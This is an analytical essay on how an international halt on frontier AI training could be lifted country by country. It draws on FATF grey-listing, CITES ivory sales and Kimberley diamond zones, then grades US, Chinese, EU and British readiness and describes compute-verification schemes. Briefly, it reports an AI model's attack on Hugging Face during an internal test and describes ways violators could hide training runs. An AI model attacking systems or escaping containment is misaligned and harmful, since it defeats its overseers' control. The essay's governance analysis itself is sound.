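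The report gives two sets of grades. The first, *technical compliance*, covers FATF's 40 recommendations, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers. The second, *effectiveness*, covers eleven *immediate outcomes*. Assessors ask, for example, whether supervisors find and correct weak controls at banks, police can find out who really owns a company, prosecutors convict money launderers, and courts confiscate criminals' profits. The country has to supply evidence such as case files, statistics and examples of cooperation with foreign police.

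FATF added outcomes to its assessment method in 2013 because many countries had passed the right laws but made little use of them. In 2022 it reported that 76% of the countries assessed had satisfactory laws, up from 36% a decade earlier, but that most still struggled to get results.

Outcomes are harder to judge than laws. A country with no convictions for money laundering may have little crime or lazy prosecutors, so FATF compares the results with the risks the country faces. A large financial centre should have more cases than a small island with two banks. Similarly, an AI regulator that had never found an undeclared training run might have had none to find, or might have missed them. A judging body could compare the regulator's record with the number of chips in the country, or arrange an undeclared test run at a cooperative data centre and see whether the regulator noticed.

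### How a country enters the grey list

Poor grades trigger a closer examination. Under the rules for the round of reviews that began in 2013, a country faced one if, for example, it fell short on 20 or more of the 40 recommendations or got the lowest grade on at least six of the eleven outcomes. FATF members could also nominate a country over a specific risk. The country then normally had a year to improve before FATF decided whether to list it.

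The *grey list*, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", is for countries that have agreed to an action plan with deadlines. The *black list* is for the most serious cases, and in 2025 it contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF calls on governments to take protective measures against black-listed countries. Many banks apply extra checks to customers from grey-listed countries, although FATF does not ask them to treat every such customer as high risk. The European Union usually adds grey-listed countries to its own list, which makes extra checks compulsory.

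A country on the grey list reports its progress up to three times a year. When FATF members agree that it has substantially completed the plan, they send a team to confirm that the reforms have started and are working, and that the government intends to continue them. If the team is satisfied, the members can remove the country from the list at their next meeting.

### South Africa's exit

FATF published its review of South Africa in October 2021. The country fell short on 20 recommendations and did no better than "moderate" on any of the eleven outcomes. Corruption under President Jacob Zuma had damaged the police, the tax service and the prosecutors, who would all have to enforce any new law.

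South Africa's parliament amended several laws, and the president signed the changes in December 2022. Among other things, the amendments required companies and trusts to record their real owners. FATF still put South Africa on the grey list on 24 February 2023 because the country had shown few practical results. It had to complete 22 actions. Some concerned supervision and ownership records, but others required results, such as more requests to foreign governments for evidence.

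By February 2025 South Africa had dealt with 20 of the 22 items in its plan. The last two required a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions of complex money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF decided in June that the country had substantially completed the plan, and its team visited at the end of July. FATF removed South Africa from the list on 24 October 2025, together with Nigeria, Mozambique and Burkina Faso.

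South Africa came off the list 32 months after it was listed and four years after the critical report. New laws took just over a year of that time, and the country spent much of the rest producing cases that FATF could count. The plan asked for more investigations and prosecutions but did not require South Africa to convict the main suspects in its largest corruption scandal. The Gupta brothers, businessmen whom investigators accuse of looting state companies with Zuma's help, were still abroad when the country left the list.

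An AI scheme could use FATF's sequence of a public plan, regular reports, a final visit and a decision by members. But the visit lasts only a few days and relies on evidence the government has already submitted. A similar visit might show that a regulator existed and was busy, but would be unlikely to uncover a hidden data centre.

### What a listing costs

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, covers 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. It compares the foreign money flowing into countries while they were on the grey list with flows into the same countries at other times and into countries that were not listed.

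The effect of listing on capital flows is hard to isolate because listed countries may also have had a banking crisis, a coup or falling export prices, each of which would put off investors. Kida and Paetzold had many such factors to consider and relatively few listings to study, so they used a machine-learning method that picks out the factors that best predict either listing or capital flows. They then estimated the effect of listing with those factors held constant.

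They found that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. In separate estimates, foreign direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows, including bank loans, by 3.6%.

The method can only adjust for things that someone has measured. If investors noticed that a government was becoming more corrupt before the statistics showed it, they might have left for the same reason that FATF acted, and the study's estimate of the listing's effect would be too large. The estimate could also be too small. South Africa's investors had 16 months' warning between the critical report and the listing, so some money may have left before the period in which the study's method would measure the effect.

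Other research suggests a smaller or less regular effect. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki studied payments between banks in 2016, using records from the SWIFT messaging network. They found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before, and they found limited evidence of an effect on trade. *Economic Consequences of Greylisting by the Financial Action Task Force* (2023), by Louis de Koker, John Howell and Nicholas Morris, reviewed the later evidence, including the IMF paper, and found mixed results that depended heavily on the country.

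The 7.6% figure is therefore best treated as a high estimate for emerging economies. It would be a poor guide to China or the United States, which were not in the sample and whose companies depend less on the goodwill of foreign banks.

Listing can change what governments do, even if its exact cost is uncertain. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries were quicker to adopt the laws FATF wanted. She argues that pressure from banks and investors is an important reason. She mainly measured whether countries passed the laws, not whether they enforced them.

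### Objections to the ratings

Some governments think politics decides who gets listed. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and had to complete 34 actions. In 2021 India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, reportedly told members of his party that Indian efforts had kept Pakistan on the list. Pakistani officials took this as proof that India had misused the process.

However, Pakistan's controls were poor. A regional review in 2019 gave it the lowest grade on ten of the eleven outcomes. A rival may have drawn FATF's attention to these failings, but it did not invent them. That is only a partial defence, since other countries with bad controls may have had no powerful enemy to point them out. In 2024 FATF changed its criteria to focus on its own members, high-income countries and those with financial sectors worth more than $10 billion. It expected this to roughly halve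 the number of low-capacity countries under review.

Critics also complain that governments learn to satisfy assessors without catching criminals. Ronald Pol, a researcher from New Zealand, argued in 2020 that the whole system recovers less than 0.1% of criminal money and costs firms and taxpayers far more than it recovers. FATF's defenders reply that its outcome tests exist to discourage empty reforms, and that recovered money leaves out crimes that the controls deter. Nobody can measure deterrence well, so the available figures can't settle the argument. Outcome tests are still probably harder to fake than tests of legislation, though South Africa's last two actions suggest that assessors may count an increase in activity as an outcome.

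Russia's case divided FATF more openly. The organisation suspended Russia's membership on the first anniversary of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, at the same meeting that put South Africa on the grey list. It said the war contradicted its principles of security and cooperation, although Russia's 2019 review had been fairly good. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to put Russia on the black list. By late 2025 the members had not agreed to do so, but they had warned about the risks of dealing with Russia. Critics of Russia think FATF has been too timid, while Russia thinks a technical body has taken sides. FATF did at least keep membership separate from its assessments, because suspending a member does not change its grades.

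Aviation regulators had a more technical reason to act against Russia. After sanctions in 2022, Russia put leased foreign aircraft on its own register while they were still registered abroad, which made it unclear who was responsible for their safety. Airways reported that ICAO warned Russia in June and set a deadline of 14 September. ICAO later gave Russia a red flag. The EU also banned Russian airlines, and its transport commissioner at the time, Adina Vălean, insisted that the ban was "not another sanction", according to Travel Tomorrow. She could point to a specific rule that Russia had broken. A judging body for AI would be more convincing if it could do the same, especially when failing a country that most of its members disliked.

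The FAA's ratings raise a different problem, because one powerful country grades all the others. The United States can reply that it applies ICAO's standards instead of its own, and that the Chicago Convention, aviation's founding treaty, lets every country decide who flies into its territory. ICAO also audits the United States. But a low rating from Washington hurts far more than one from a small country, and the FAA has its own failures. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, most other major regulators grounded the model before the FAA did.

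FATF's members make decisions collectively, but they have an advantage over non-member countries. In its 2016 review, FATF gave the United States the lowest possible grade for its rules on disclosing who owns a company, but the country did well enough elsewhere to avoid the triggers for the grey list. In 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from a new ownership-reporting requirement that Congress had created partly to fix that weakness.

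## Trade bans lifted in stages: southern African ivory and Central African diamonds

Governments banned exports of ivory and diamonds, then let some places resume while the ban still held for others. These are the closest existing cases to a halt on AI training that ends one country at a time. A poor rating from the FAA or FATF, by contrast, restricts business that used to be legal. Legal trade in ivory and diamonds can also provide cover for illegal trade, a problem that hardly arises in aviation.

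### What a country had to show before selling ivory

In 1989 the members of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) moved all African elephants to Appendix I, the treaty's list of species banned from international commercial trade. Poaching slowed for several years. By the 1990s Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe had healthy herds and large stores of tusks they wanted to sell.

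At a conference in Harare in 1997, a first proposal to let them do so fell three votes short, according to Mail & Guardian's *Cites approves ivory trade compromise* (1997). A compromise then won the necessary two-thirds majority. It moved the three countries' elephants to Appendix II, which permits regulated trade, and allowed one experimental sale to Japan no earlier than 1999. CITES's *Decision 10.1 Part A* (1999) lists the conditions. Among other things, each country had to:

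- correct the weaknesses in enforcement that a panel of experts had found;
- give up its reservation, a legal opt-out from the 1989 ban;
- commit itself to working with foreign law enforcement;
- set up a way to spend the proceeds on elephant conservation.

The treaty's staff, the Secretariat, visited the three sellers and Japan in November 1998 to check. The Standing Committee, a smaller group of member governments that acts between conferences, then made the decision.

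In Namibia the inspectors found that police guarded the tusks around the clock and a database covered every piece. Zimbabwe's records passed random checks, although its wildlife department had been barred from filling vacancies for years. In Botswana, staff had copied the paper records into a computer and destroyed the originals, and someone had then apparently erased several thousand of the entries by accident. The inspectors could not confirm where any of Botswana's ivory received before 30 October 1996 had come from.

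In February 1999 the Standing Committee cleared Namibia and Zimbabwe but made Botswana wait for another inspection (CITES newsletter, 1999). Botswana passed in time to hold its auction in April with the others. Inspectors registered the bidders, weighed the ivory and watched customs officers seal the crates, then checked the seals in Japan in July. The auctions raised about $5 million. CITES's *Verification of Compliance with the Precautionary Undertakings* (1999) also records the Secretariat's complaint that the work had taken a lot of its money and staff for only three sellers and one buyer.

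### A clause for stopping the trade again

The 1997 compromise also required a way to halt the trade. Under CITES's *Operational Procedure Regarding Implementation of Paragraph g) of Decision 10.1, Part A* (1999), the Secretariat would recommend a halt if a country broke the conditions. It would also recommend one if it concluded that the sale had substantially increased illegal hunting or trade.

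To use the second ground, the Secretariat needed to know how much poaching there had been before the sale, but in 1999 it had no systematic figures. CITES later set up a programme called Monitoring the Illegal Killing of Elephants (MIKE), in which field staff in Africa and Asia record the carcasses they find and judge how each animal died.

In 2002 the members approved a second sale, by Botswana, Namibia and South Africa. They rejected requests from Zimbabwe and Zambia, which the United States thought could not control poaching, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior. This time the sale had to wait for baseline data from MIKE. The Standing Committee found the data incomplete in 2006 and accepted them in June 2007, according to the African Wildlife Foundation's *African Governments Reach Consensus on Ivory Sales*. Zimbabwe joined the sale that year, and the four sellers accepted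 a nine-year moratorium on new requests.

Buying countries also had to qualify, which required the Secretariat to verify that their laws and domestic controls were strong enough to prevent re-export. Japan passed easily, but China did not, according to the timeline in a working paper by the economist Solomon Hsiang and the ecologist Nitin Sekar.

| Year | What happened to China's request |
|---|---|
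| 2005 | A technical team praised China's registration system, but the Standing Committee refused because so much illegal ivory went there |
| 2006 | The committee postponed a decision |
| 2007 | The committee split six to six, so the request failed |
| 2008 | Inspectors reported no irregularities in March, and the committee approved China in July |

Hsiang and Sekar thought conditions in China had been much the same in 2007, when the committee refused to approve it as an ivory buyer. At auctions in late 2008, China bought 62 tonnes of ivory and Japan bought 45. The ivory reached Asia early the next year.

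### Did the 2008 sale increase poaching?

Supporters of the sale expected legal ivory to satisfy some buyers, which would lower the price and make poaching less profitable. Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, add two effects that work in the opposite direction. Seeing ivory on open sale may attract new customers, some of whom buy smuggled pieces. Legal ivory also makes illegal ivory easier to hide. In their model, the change in the illegal trade is

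*Q* × (−*s* + *a* × *s* + *b* × *d*) / (*s* + *d*)

Here *Q* is the amount of legal ivory sold. When the price rises by one unit, smugglers supply *s* more tonnes and buyers want *d* fewer. Each legal tonne directly adds *a* tonnes to the demand for illegal ivory and *b* tonnes to its supply.

Suppose that *s* and *d* are equal and a government sells 100 tonnes. If *a* and *b* are both zero, the sale displaces 50 tonnes of illegal ivory. If they are both 0.6, the illegal trade grows by 10 tonnes. These numbers are invented, but they show that a legal sale can increase the illegal trade even while it takes some customers away from smugglers.

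Some evidence suggests that legal ivory helped dealers disguise smuggled ivory. In China, any carving larger than a trinket needed a card with its photograph. Dealers sold carvings without their cards, then used the cards to pass off similar smuggled pieces as legal, and the cards themselves became worth money.

Hsiang and Sekar measured the overall effect using the share of elephant deaths at each MIKE site caused by poachers. The share is more useful than the number of poached elephants, because rangers who search harder find more carcasses, poached and unpoached alike. The data covered 77 sites from 2003 to 2013. After allowing for lasting differences between sites, they looked for a sudden change in the share in 2008.

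The share of elephant deaths caused by poaching averaged 0.34 before the sale, then jumped by 0.13 to 0.47. For every 100 elephants that died in other ways, the number poached rose from about 52 to about 89, which would be a 72% increase in poaching if other deaths stayed constant. Other deaths were slightly lower in 2008, so Hsiang and Sekar estimated a 66% increase. They found no similar jump in natural deaths or in Chinese purchases of gold and jewellery.

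The experts who advise CITES on its monitoring rejected the paper. CITES's *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016) argues that poaching had been climbing since 2006, with no abrupt change in 2008. It names other possible causes of the increase, including the financial crisis, cheaper shipping and the moratorium on further sales. It also objects that the paper gave every site the same weight, however many carcasses rangers had found there.

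In *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, Do, Levchenko and Ma found the jump only at the smaller sites. At a site with three carcasses, reclassifying one as poached can raise the poached share from one-third to two-thirds. Reclassifying seven of the almost 1,000 carcasses found in 2008 was enough to make the jump statistically insignificant. They suspected that better training had led rangers to identify more poaching. They found no break in ivory prices in 2008.

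*Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* (Hsiang and Sekar, 2016) replied that weighting each site by its average number of carcasses left the jump almost unchanged, at 0.128 instead of 0.129. Critics had weighted each year's figure by that year's carcasses, which gives more weight to years of heavy poaching. Shipping costs fell in 2009 and members agreed to the moratorium in 2007, so neither matched the timing of the jump. Hsiang and Sekar's model is also consistent with steady prices, since new demand pushes the price up while easier smuggling pushes it down.

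The reply answers the objection about weights better than the one about small sites, where a few doubtful verdicts could still matter. The public figures are also annual, so they cannot show whether poaching rose before or after the committee approved China in July 2008. Hsiang and Sekar asked for monthly figures, but CITES's agreements with the elephant countries prevented their release.

It is therefore plausible but unproven that the sale caused a sudden increase in poaching. Neither side's figures show the lasting fall that supporters hoped for. The halting clause would have helped little, because the ivory was already in Asia by the time anyone could compare poaching before and after the sale.

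### Approving diamond exports zone by zone

Under the Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, governments certify that rough diamonds have not financed rebels, and members refuse stones without a certificate. Industry and campaign groups take part as observers. In May 2013, after rebels overthrew the government of the Central African Republic, the members suspended the country's exports. Dealers inside the country could still buy and store diamonds.

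The members agreed to a partial return in 2015. The Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision on Resumption of Exports of Rough Diamonds* (2015) allowed exports from "compliant zones", each of which was a *sous-préfecture*, a local administrative district. The rules are in the Kimberley Process' *Operational Framework for Resumption of Exports of Rough Diamonds*. A zone had to show that:

- the government controlled it, through its officials, mining authorities and police;
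- there was no evidence of systematic activity by rebels or armed groups that affected controls on diamonds;
- people and goods could move freely;
- the required monitoring was in place.

A national committee of officials, diamond traders and local campaigners proposed each zone, and a monitoring team from the Kimberley Process had to agree before the zone could open. Either body could end a zone's approval without the other. This arrangement is useful for an AI scheme because a government cannot approve itself but can still act quickly against a problem at home.

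Officials photographed the diamonds from an approved zone and sent them to the capital in tamper-resistant bags under escort. The monitoring team compared the size and quality of each shipment with what it expected from that area, and looked for odd changes in the statistics. Dealers had to keep stones from other zones separate and could not export them.

Berbérati became the first approved zone in April 2016, and three more followed in August, according to National Jeweler's *Diamond Exports to Resume from 3 More Areas of CAR* (2016). By 2019 there were eight, all in the south-west. Traders complained that the checks took too long, and the monitoring team cut its deadline from two weeks to one. In 2019 Kimberley Process members let the government export from the eight zones without prior approval, with the team checking afterwards. This was initially a one-year trial, according to the World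 Diamond Council's *Steps you need to take due to the restructuring by Kimberley Process*. No further zones qualified, so most mining areas remained closed.

### Consensus and the end of the suspension

Members of the Kimberley Process decide by consensus, so one government can block a change. The 2015 agreement reduced this problem by requiring consensus only once, to set the rules, and letting the monitoring team decide on each zone. A similar division in an AI scheme could prevent one government from blocking another country's qualification, provided that rivals first accepted the rules.

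Lifting the whole suspension still required every member's agreement. *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*, by the Belgian research institute IPIS, describes how members reached it. Russia raised the idea when it held the chair in 2020 and 2021. The United Arab Emirates pressed harder as chair in 2024, and its representative visited the Central African Republic that February. A review mission followed in September, and members lifted the suspension at their meeting in Dubai in November. Most of the country's official diamond exports in recent years had gone through Dubai, so the United Arab Emirates had a commercial interest in the result.

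IPIS, which belongs to a coalition of campaign groups that takes part in the Kimberley Process, was unhappy with the decision. It thinks the debate was mostly political and largely ignored reports of insecurity in mining areas. Armed groups still controlled parts of the north-east and were exploiting diamonds there, so those areas would presumably have failed the tests for a compliant zone. The members still reopened the whole country, and asked it only to report on its progress in 2025.

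The need for consensus had made the suspension hard to lift, but once the members agreed to lift it, they did not have to apply the tests they had used for each zone. IPIS also doubts that they will ever agree to suspend another country.

### Smuggling from closed zones

The suspension did not stop the trade. United Nations experts estimated in 2014 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 carats out of the country since the suspension began. IPIS says that criminal networks and mercenaries profited, while miners received lower prices. Many miners switched to gold, which was not under sanctions and became a growing source of money for armed groups.

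The official production figures give a rough idea of how much remained outside the system. Engineering News' *Diamonds bring new life to war-torn Central African Republic* puts annual capacity before the suspension at 840,000 carats. The Kimberley Process' *Central African Republic* page records production of about 113,000 carats for 2025, after the suspension ended. Smuggling cannot account for the whole difference, because fighting closed mines and miners left to mine gold.

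This evidence mostly concerns diamonds traded outside the legal system. There is less evidence that smugglers passed stones from closed zones through approved ones, although the monitoring team's checks show that it took the possibility seriously. IPIS expects more of this now that the whole country can export. A sharp rise in exports would normally look suspicious, but it could now mean that miners are selling legally again. Russian sellers could also send sanctioned diamonds to the country and export them as local stones.

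### How a restart in one country could help violators elsewhere

An AI halt would face both kinds of leak. While the halt binds every country, any frontier training run that inspectors find is a violation. Once one country qualifies to resume training, inspectors would also have to establish whose run it is and whether that country's qualification covers it.

A developer from a country still under the halt could hide a training run most easily by renting computing power in a qualified country, where the run would look much like the legal ones around it. Methods for tracing AI chips might show where the hardware is but not who is using it, so the regulator would still have to identify the real customer.

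China's ivory cards suggest that each permit should cover one training run, record its hardware, developer and amount of computation, and expire when the run ends. A general licence for a data centre would be much easier to reuse for other runs.

Model weights pose a different problem, because someone who stole a legal model could use it directly for forbidden work. They could improve it without repeating the enormous pretraining run that the halt forbids, using much less computation, perhaps little enough to escape notice. Inspectors can estimate where a parcel of diamonds came from, but a copied file may contain no sign of the country it left.

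The ivory case is good evidence that legal goods can hide illegal ones, but the evidence that they increase the total is disputed. The ivory trade involves many poachers, dealers and buyers, whereas few organisations can train a frontier model. Violators of a training ban should therefore be easier to watch, though each one could do far more damage. The diamond case is better evidence that smugglers go around a ban and that commercial pressure weakens controls, but it provides little evidence of how much illegal activity an approved zone can hide.

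Qualification could also reduce cheating, as supporters of legal ivory hoped legal sales would. A company that can buy access to a strong foreign model has less reason to train one secretly. But a government that fears depending on a rival may feel more pressure to cheat, so the effect would probably vary by country.

Measuring these effects would require figures from before the first restart. CITES held its first ivory sale without such figures and spent years collecting them for the second. Parties to an AI agreement would need to count each country's chips, and test how often inspectors miss an undeclared run, while the halt still applied to everyone. Governments would also have to agree in advance to release the detailed data. Otherwise, the argument over whether the first restart had caused more cheating could last as long as the one over ivory.

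## How the United States, China, the EU and Britain would fare in a review today

The United States, China, the European Union and Britain would probably all fail a readiness review held in December 2026. Most frontier training takes place in the United States and China. The EU has the most detailed law on large AI models, and Britain has one of the most experienced government teams for testing them. Nobody has carried out such a review, so any verdict must rely on published rules, company promises and news reports, which reveal much less about China than about the others.

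### Who could stop a training run

No American official has clear legal authority to stop a company from training a frontier model because it looks unsafe. A president might try using emergency powers, but nobody has tested them for this purpose, and President Trump is unlikely to try. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which his administration calls super intelligence.

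The Trump administration relies on an accord that the president signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump described the accord as morally binding (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026), but a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

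A reviewer would have had little to inspect by early December. The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

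An executive order from June also relies on cooperation. It set up a government review of frontier models before release, which PPC Land (2026) describes as voluntary. A developer could decline the review and still release its model, and the review comes after training has finished. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

Some American states have gone further. California's law, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general cannot stop a training run but can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 1% of the cost of a $100 million run. New York and Illinois have also passed laws, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

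The White House has opposed some of these efforts. It told Utah's senate leader in February that a similar bill there was "unfixable", and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Two federal bills would change the position, though neither would give a regulator control over training:

- *The FRONTIER Act* would use the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. As introduced, it would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which make up much of California's law. It grew out of a June draft that would have blocked state AI rules for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. One of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, now wants stricter state laws to survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy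 Roundup*, report that her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.
- *The AI Kill Switch Act* would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

The kill switch would not cover a model still in training, because the model would have earned no revenue, and this limits its use in a halt. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if training cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill also leaves out incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

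Democrats will control the next Congress, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to proceed, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a federal law would need Republican votes, and probably many of them if Trump objected. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in several areas but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

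The European Commission has more power over AI developers than any American regulator. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a *systemic risk* and places stricter duties on its developer. The Commission can demand documents, test models, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

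The European Commission's powers under the AI Act mainly concern models that companies want to sell. The Commission has no clear power to halt a training run midway, and a company that wanted a model only for its own research might not care about losing European customers. The Act also excludes military and national security uses. Most of the largest training runs take place outside Europe, where Commission officials cannot enter a data centre without the host country's permission.

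The Chinese government could probably stop a training run faster than the other three. Its regulators already give technology companies orders without passing a law first. In 2025 they reportedly told large companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. China's published rules are narrower, covering generative AI services, labels on generated content, chatbots that imitate people, and AI agents. They mostly govern what companies offer the public, so a private training run could fall outside them.

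A reviewer would also look for a track record of stopping dangerous training runs, but foreigners might never hear whether Beijing had quietly stopped one or knowingly let one continue in order to catch up with American companies.

Britain has no law on frontier AI. The government announced in 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful models but has not put a bill before Parliament. The AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' cooperation and cannot order anyone to stop training. Ministers could ask Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, to halt a training run, but they would have to pass a law if it refused.

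### A paper that grades 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, is the closest thing to a readiness review so far. Researchers at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the writing, with contributors from Cambridge and several Chinese companies. They graded countries on 22 indicators, from standards and safety research to incident reporting. The sample includes the United States, China and Britain but not the EU, although EU rules count towards the grades of France, Germany and Italy.

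Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions for each country, such as whether it has a legal duty to report AI incidents. They used the answers to place the country in one of five tiers for each indicator, from S at the top to D. Each tier has fixed conditions, so a country cannot make up for a missing power with many minor points. On incident reporting, for example, a country reaches tier A only if it has an official channel, a legal duty to report, and published evidence that officials have handled a real case.

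The paper calls tiers S and A "relatively stable arrangements". Few countries reached them on the indicators that matter most for restarting training:

| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Monitoring risk signals | 16 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Registering AI systems and auditing their activity | 6 |
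| Controlling deployment and reducing risks | 5 |

As in ICAO's aviation audits, countries did better at making rules than at enforcing them.

A high grade could still mean little for frontier training. For deployment control, a country needs a record of suspending or restricting an AI product. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025, which would presumably count. But the regulator acted over concerns about personal data, so the case doesn't show whether Italy could contain a dangerous model. None of the 130 questions covers whether anyone can stop a training run or how many chips a country has.

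The researchers acknowledge other limits. They used only public information and treated a missing document as a "no", which penalises governments that publish little. They left out military AI. Their cut-off was 31 August 2026, four weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers and a month before the White House accord. They also chose not to add the grades into a total or rank the countries. That was probably wise, but a judging body would still have to decide which failures should block a restart.

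### Safeguards before a run begins

None of the four jurisdictions requires a developer to prove that its safeguards are adequate before it starts a frontier run. The EU comes closest. A developer whose model is trained with more than 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or earlier if it knows in advance that the model will cross it. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risk. It must also protect the model and the computers that hold it against intruders. A code of practice explains how to meet these duties, but a developer can use another method if it can justify the choice.

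The Commission's AI Office, which does the checking, has had its full powers for only four months. That is too short to build the kind of record the EU demands from candidates for membership such as Montenegro. The office would also have to recruit people who understand frontier training, and companies pay them far more.

California requires a developer's safety plan to cover the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of using a model inside the company. This fills a gap, because several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that were not on sale. But each company writes its own plan, and the state mainly punishes it for failing to follow that plan. A promise of weekly security tests is easier to enforce than a promise of "appropriate" tests, so developers have a reason to keep their plans vague.

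Under the White House accord, signatories are also supposed to announce by the end of December a containment process to keep their models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Each company will hire its own auditor, who may hesitate to call a run unsafe for fear of losing the contract. Financial auditing has the same problem but still has some value.

China requires a security assessment before a company offers certain generative AI services to the public. These assessments have traditionally focused heavily on chatbots' answers, especially about politics. Many Chinese companies have also signed a voluntary safety commitment. In July, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published the second version of a framework for managing frontier risks. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well companies protect their weights or contain models during training.

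Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, as do some American ones. Security against theft makes no difference to a model that anyone can download. If a qualified country let its companies publish frontier weights, developers everywhere, including in countries that had failed the review, could download the results of its restart the same day. The review would need a rule on publication as well as on theft.

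Britain's strength is testing. The AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier systems, and its staff would be obvious candidates for reviewers. But developers decide what to show them, and British law does not require companies to act on the institute's findings.

### What outsiders could check

To confirm that a country was obeying a halt, or training only what its qualification allowed, inspectors would have to find out where the chips are, what ran on them, and what the developer was trying to build.

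No international register of AI chips exists. American export records are a partial substitute, but they count approvals, not shipments. Commerce Department records released in November showed that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, and that none had shipped by then. The records also omit chips that China makes and chips that are smuggled after a legal sale. In November the department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company that had been accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips. Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are.

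Governments can already use satellites to spot a large data centre without anyone's permission, and its power supply gives a rough idea of how many chips it could run. Inspectors could also compare the chips' serial numbers with a register now, if governments let them into the building.

Inspectors would need to know how an operator had used its chips as well as how many it had. A training run on 5,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in just over two days. The operator could instead use the same chips all year to answer customers' questions without breaking any rule.

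Ordinary logs would help, but the operator could edit them. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford, propose a scheme with two new pieces of equipment. One is simple, purpose-built hardware installed in data centres to record or check what happens there. The other is a separate data centre that both sides have examined and trust to run confidential calculations. A check could then work roughly like this:

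1. The developer declares the run, including the code and the amount of computation it plans to use.
2. The recording hardware divides the work into short segments and gives inspectors a *digital fingerprint* of each, a code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The fingerprint does not reveal what the segment contains.
3. Inspectors choose some segments at random.
4. The developer sends those segments, encrypted, to the trusted data centre.
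5. The trusted data centre repeats the calculations and tells inspectors only whether they match the declaration.

Inspectors would not have to repeat much of the run. If a fraction *f* of the segments contained forbidden work and they checked *n* segments at random, their chance of catching at least one would be

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of a run's segments are forbidden, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, however long the run is. But 1% of the hundred-day run on ten thousand chips described earlier would be about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, almost the whole of the Institute's limit, so inspectors would want to check more segments of a very large legal run.

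The method also does not cover undeclared chips, so inspectors would face the IAEA's long-standing difficulty of showing that a declaration is complete as well as correct.

Harack and colleagues judge that agreements regulating calculations in data centres are unverifiable today, but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites would need verification hardware too. They also assumed that better algorithms will keep reducing the computation a given model needs. Allowing for these problems makes their conclusion more convincing, but it is a forecast about equipment that governments have not yet built and installed at scale. If the work started in January 2027 and took the full five years, countries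 could not rely on this equipment until 2032.

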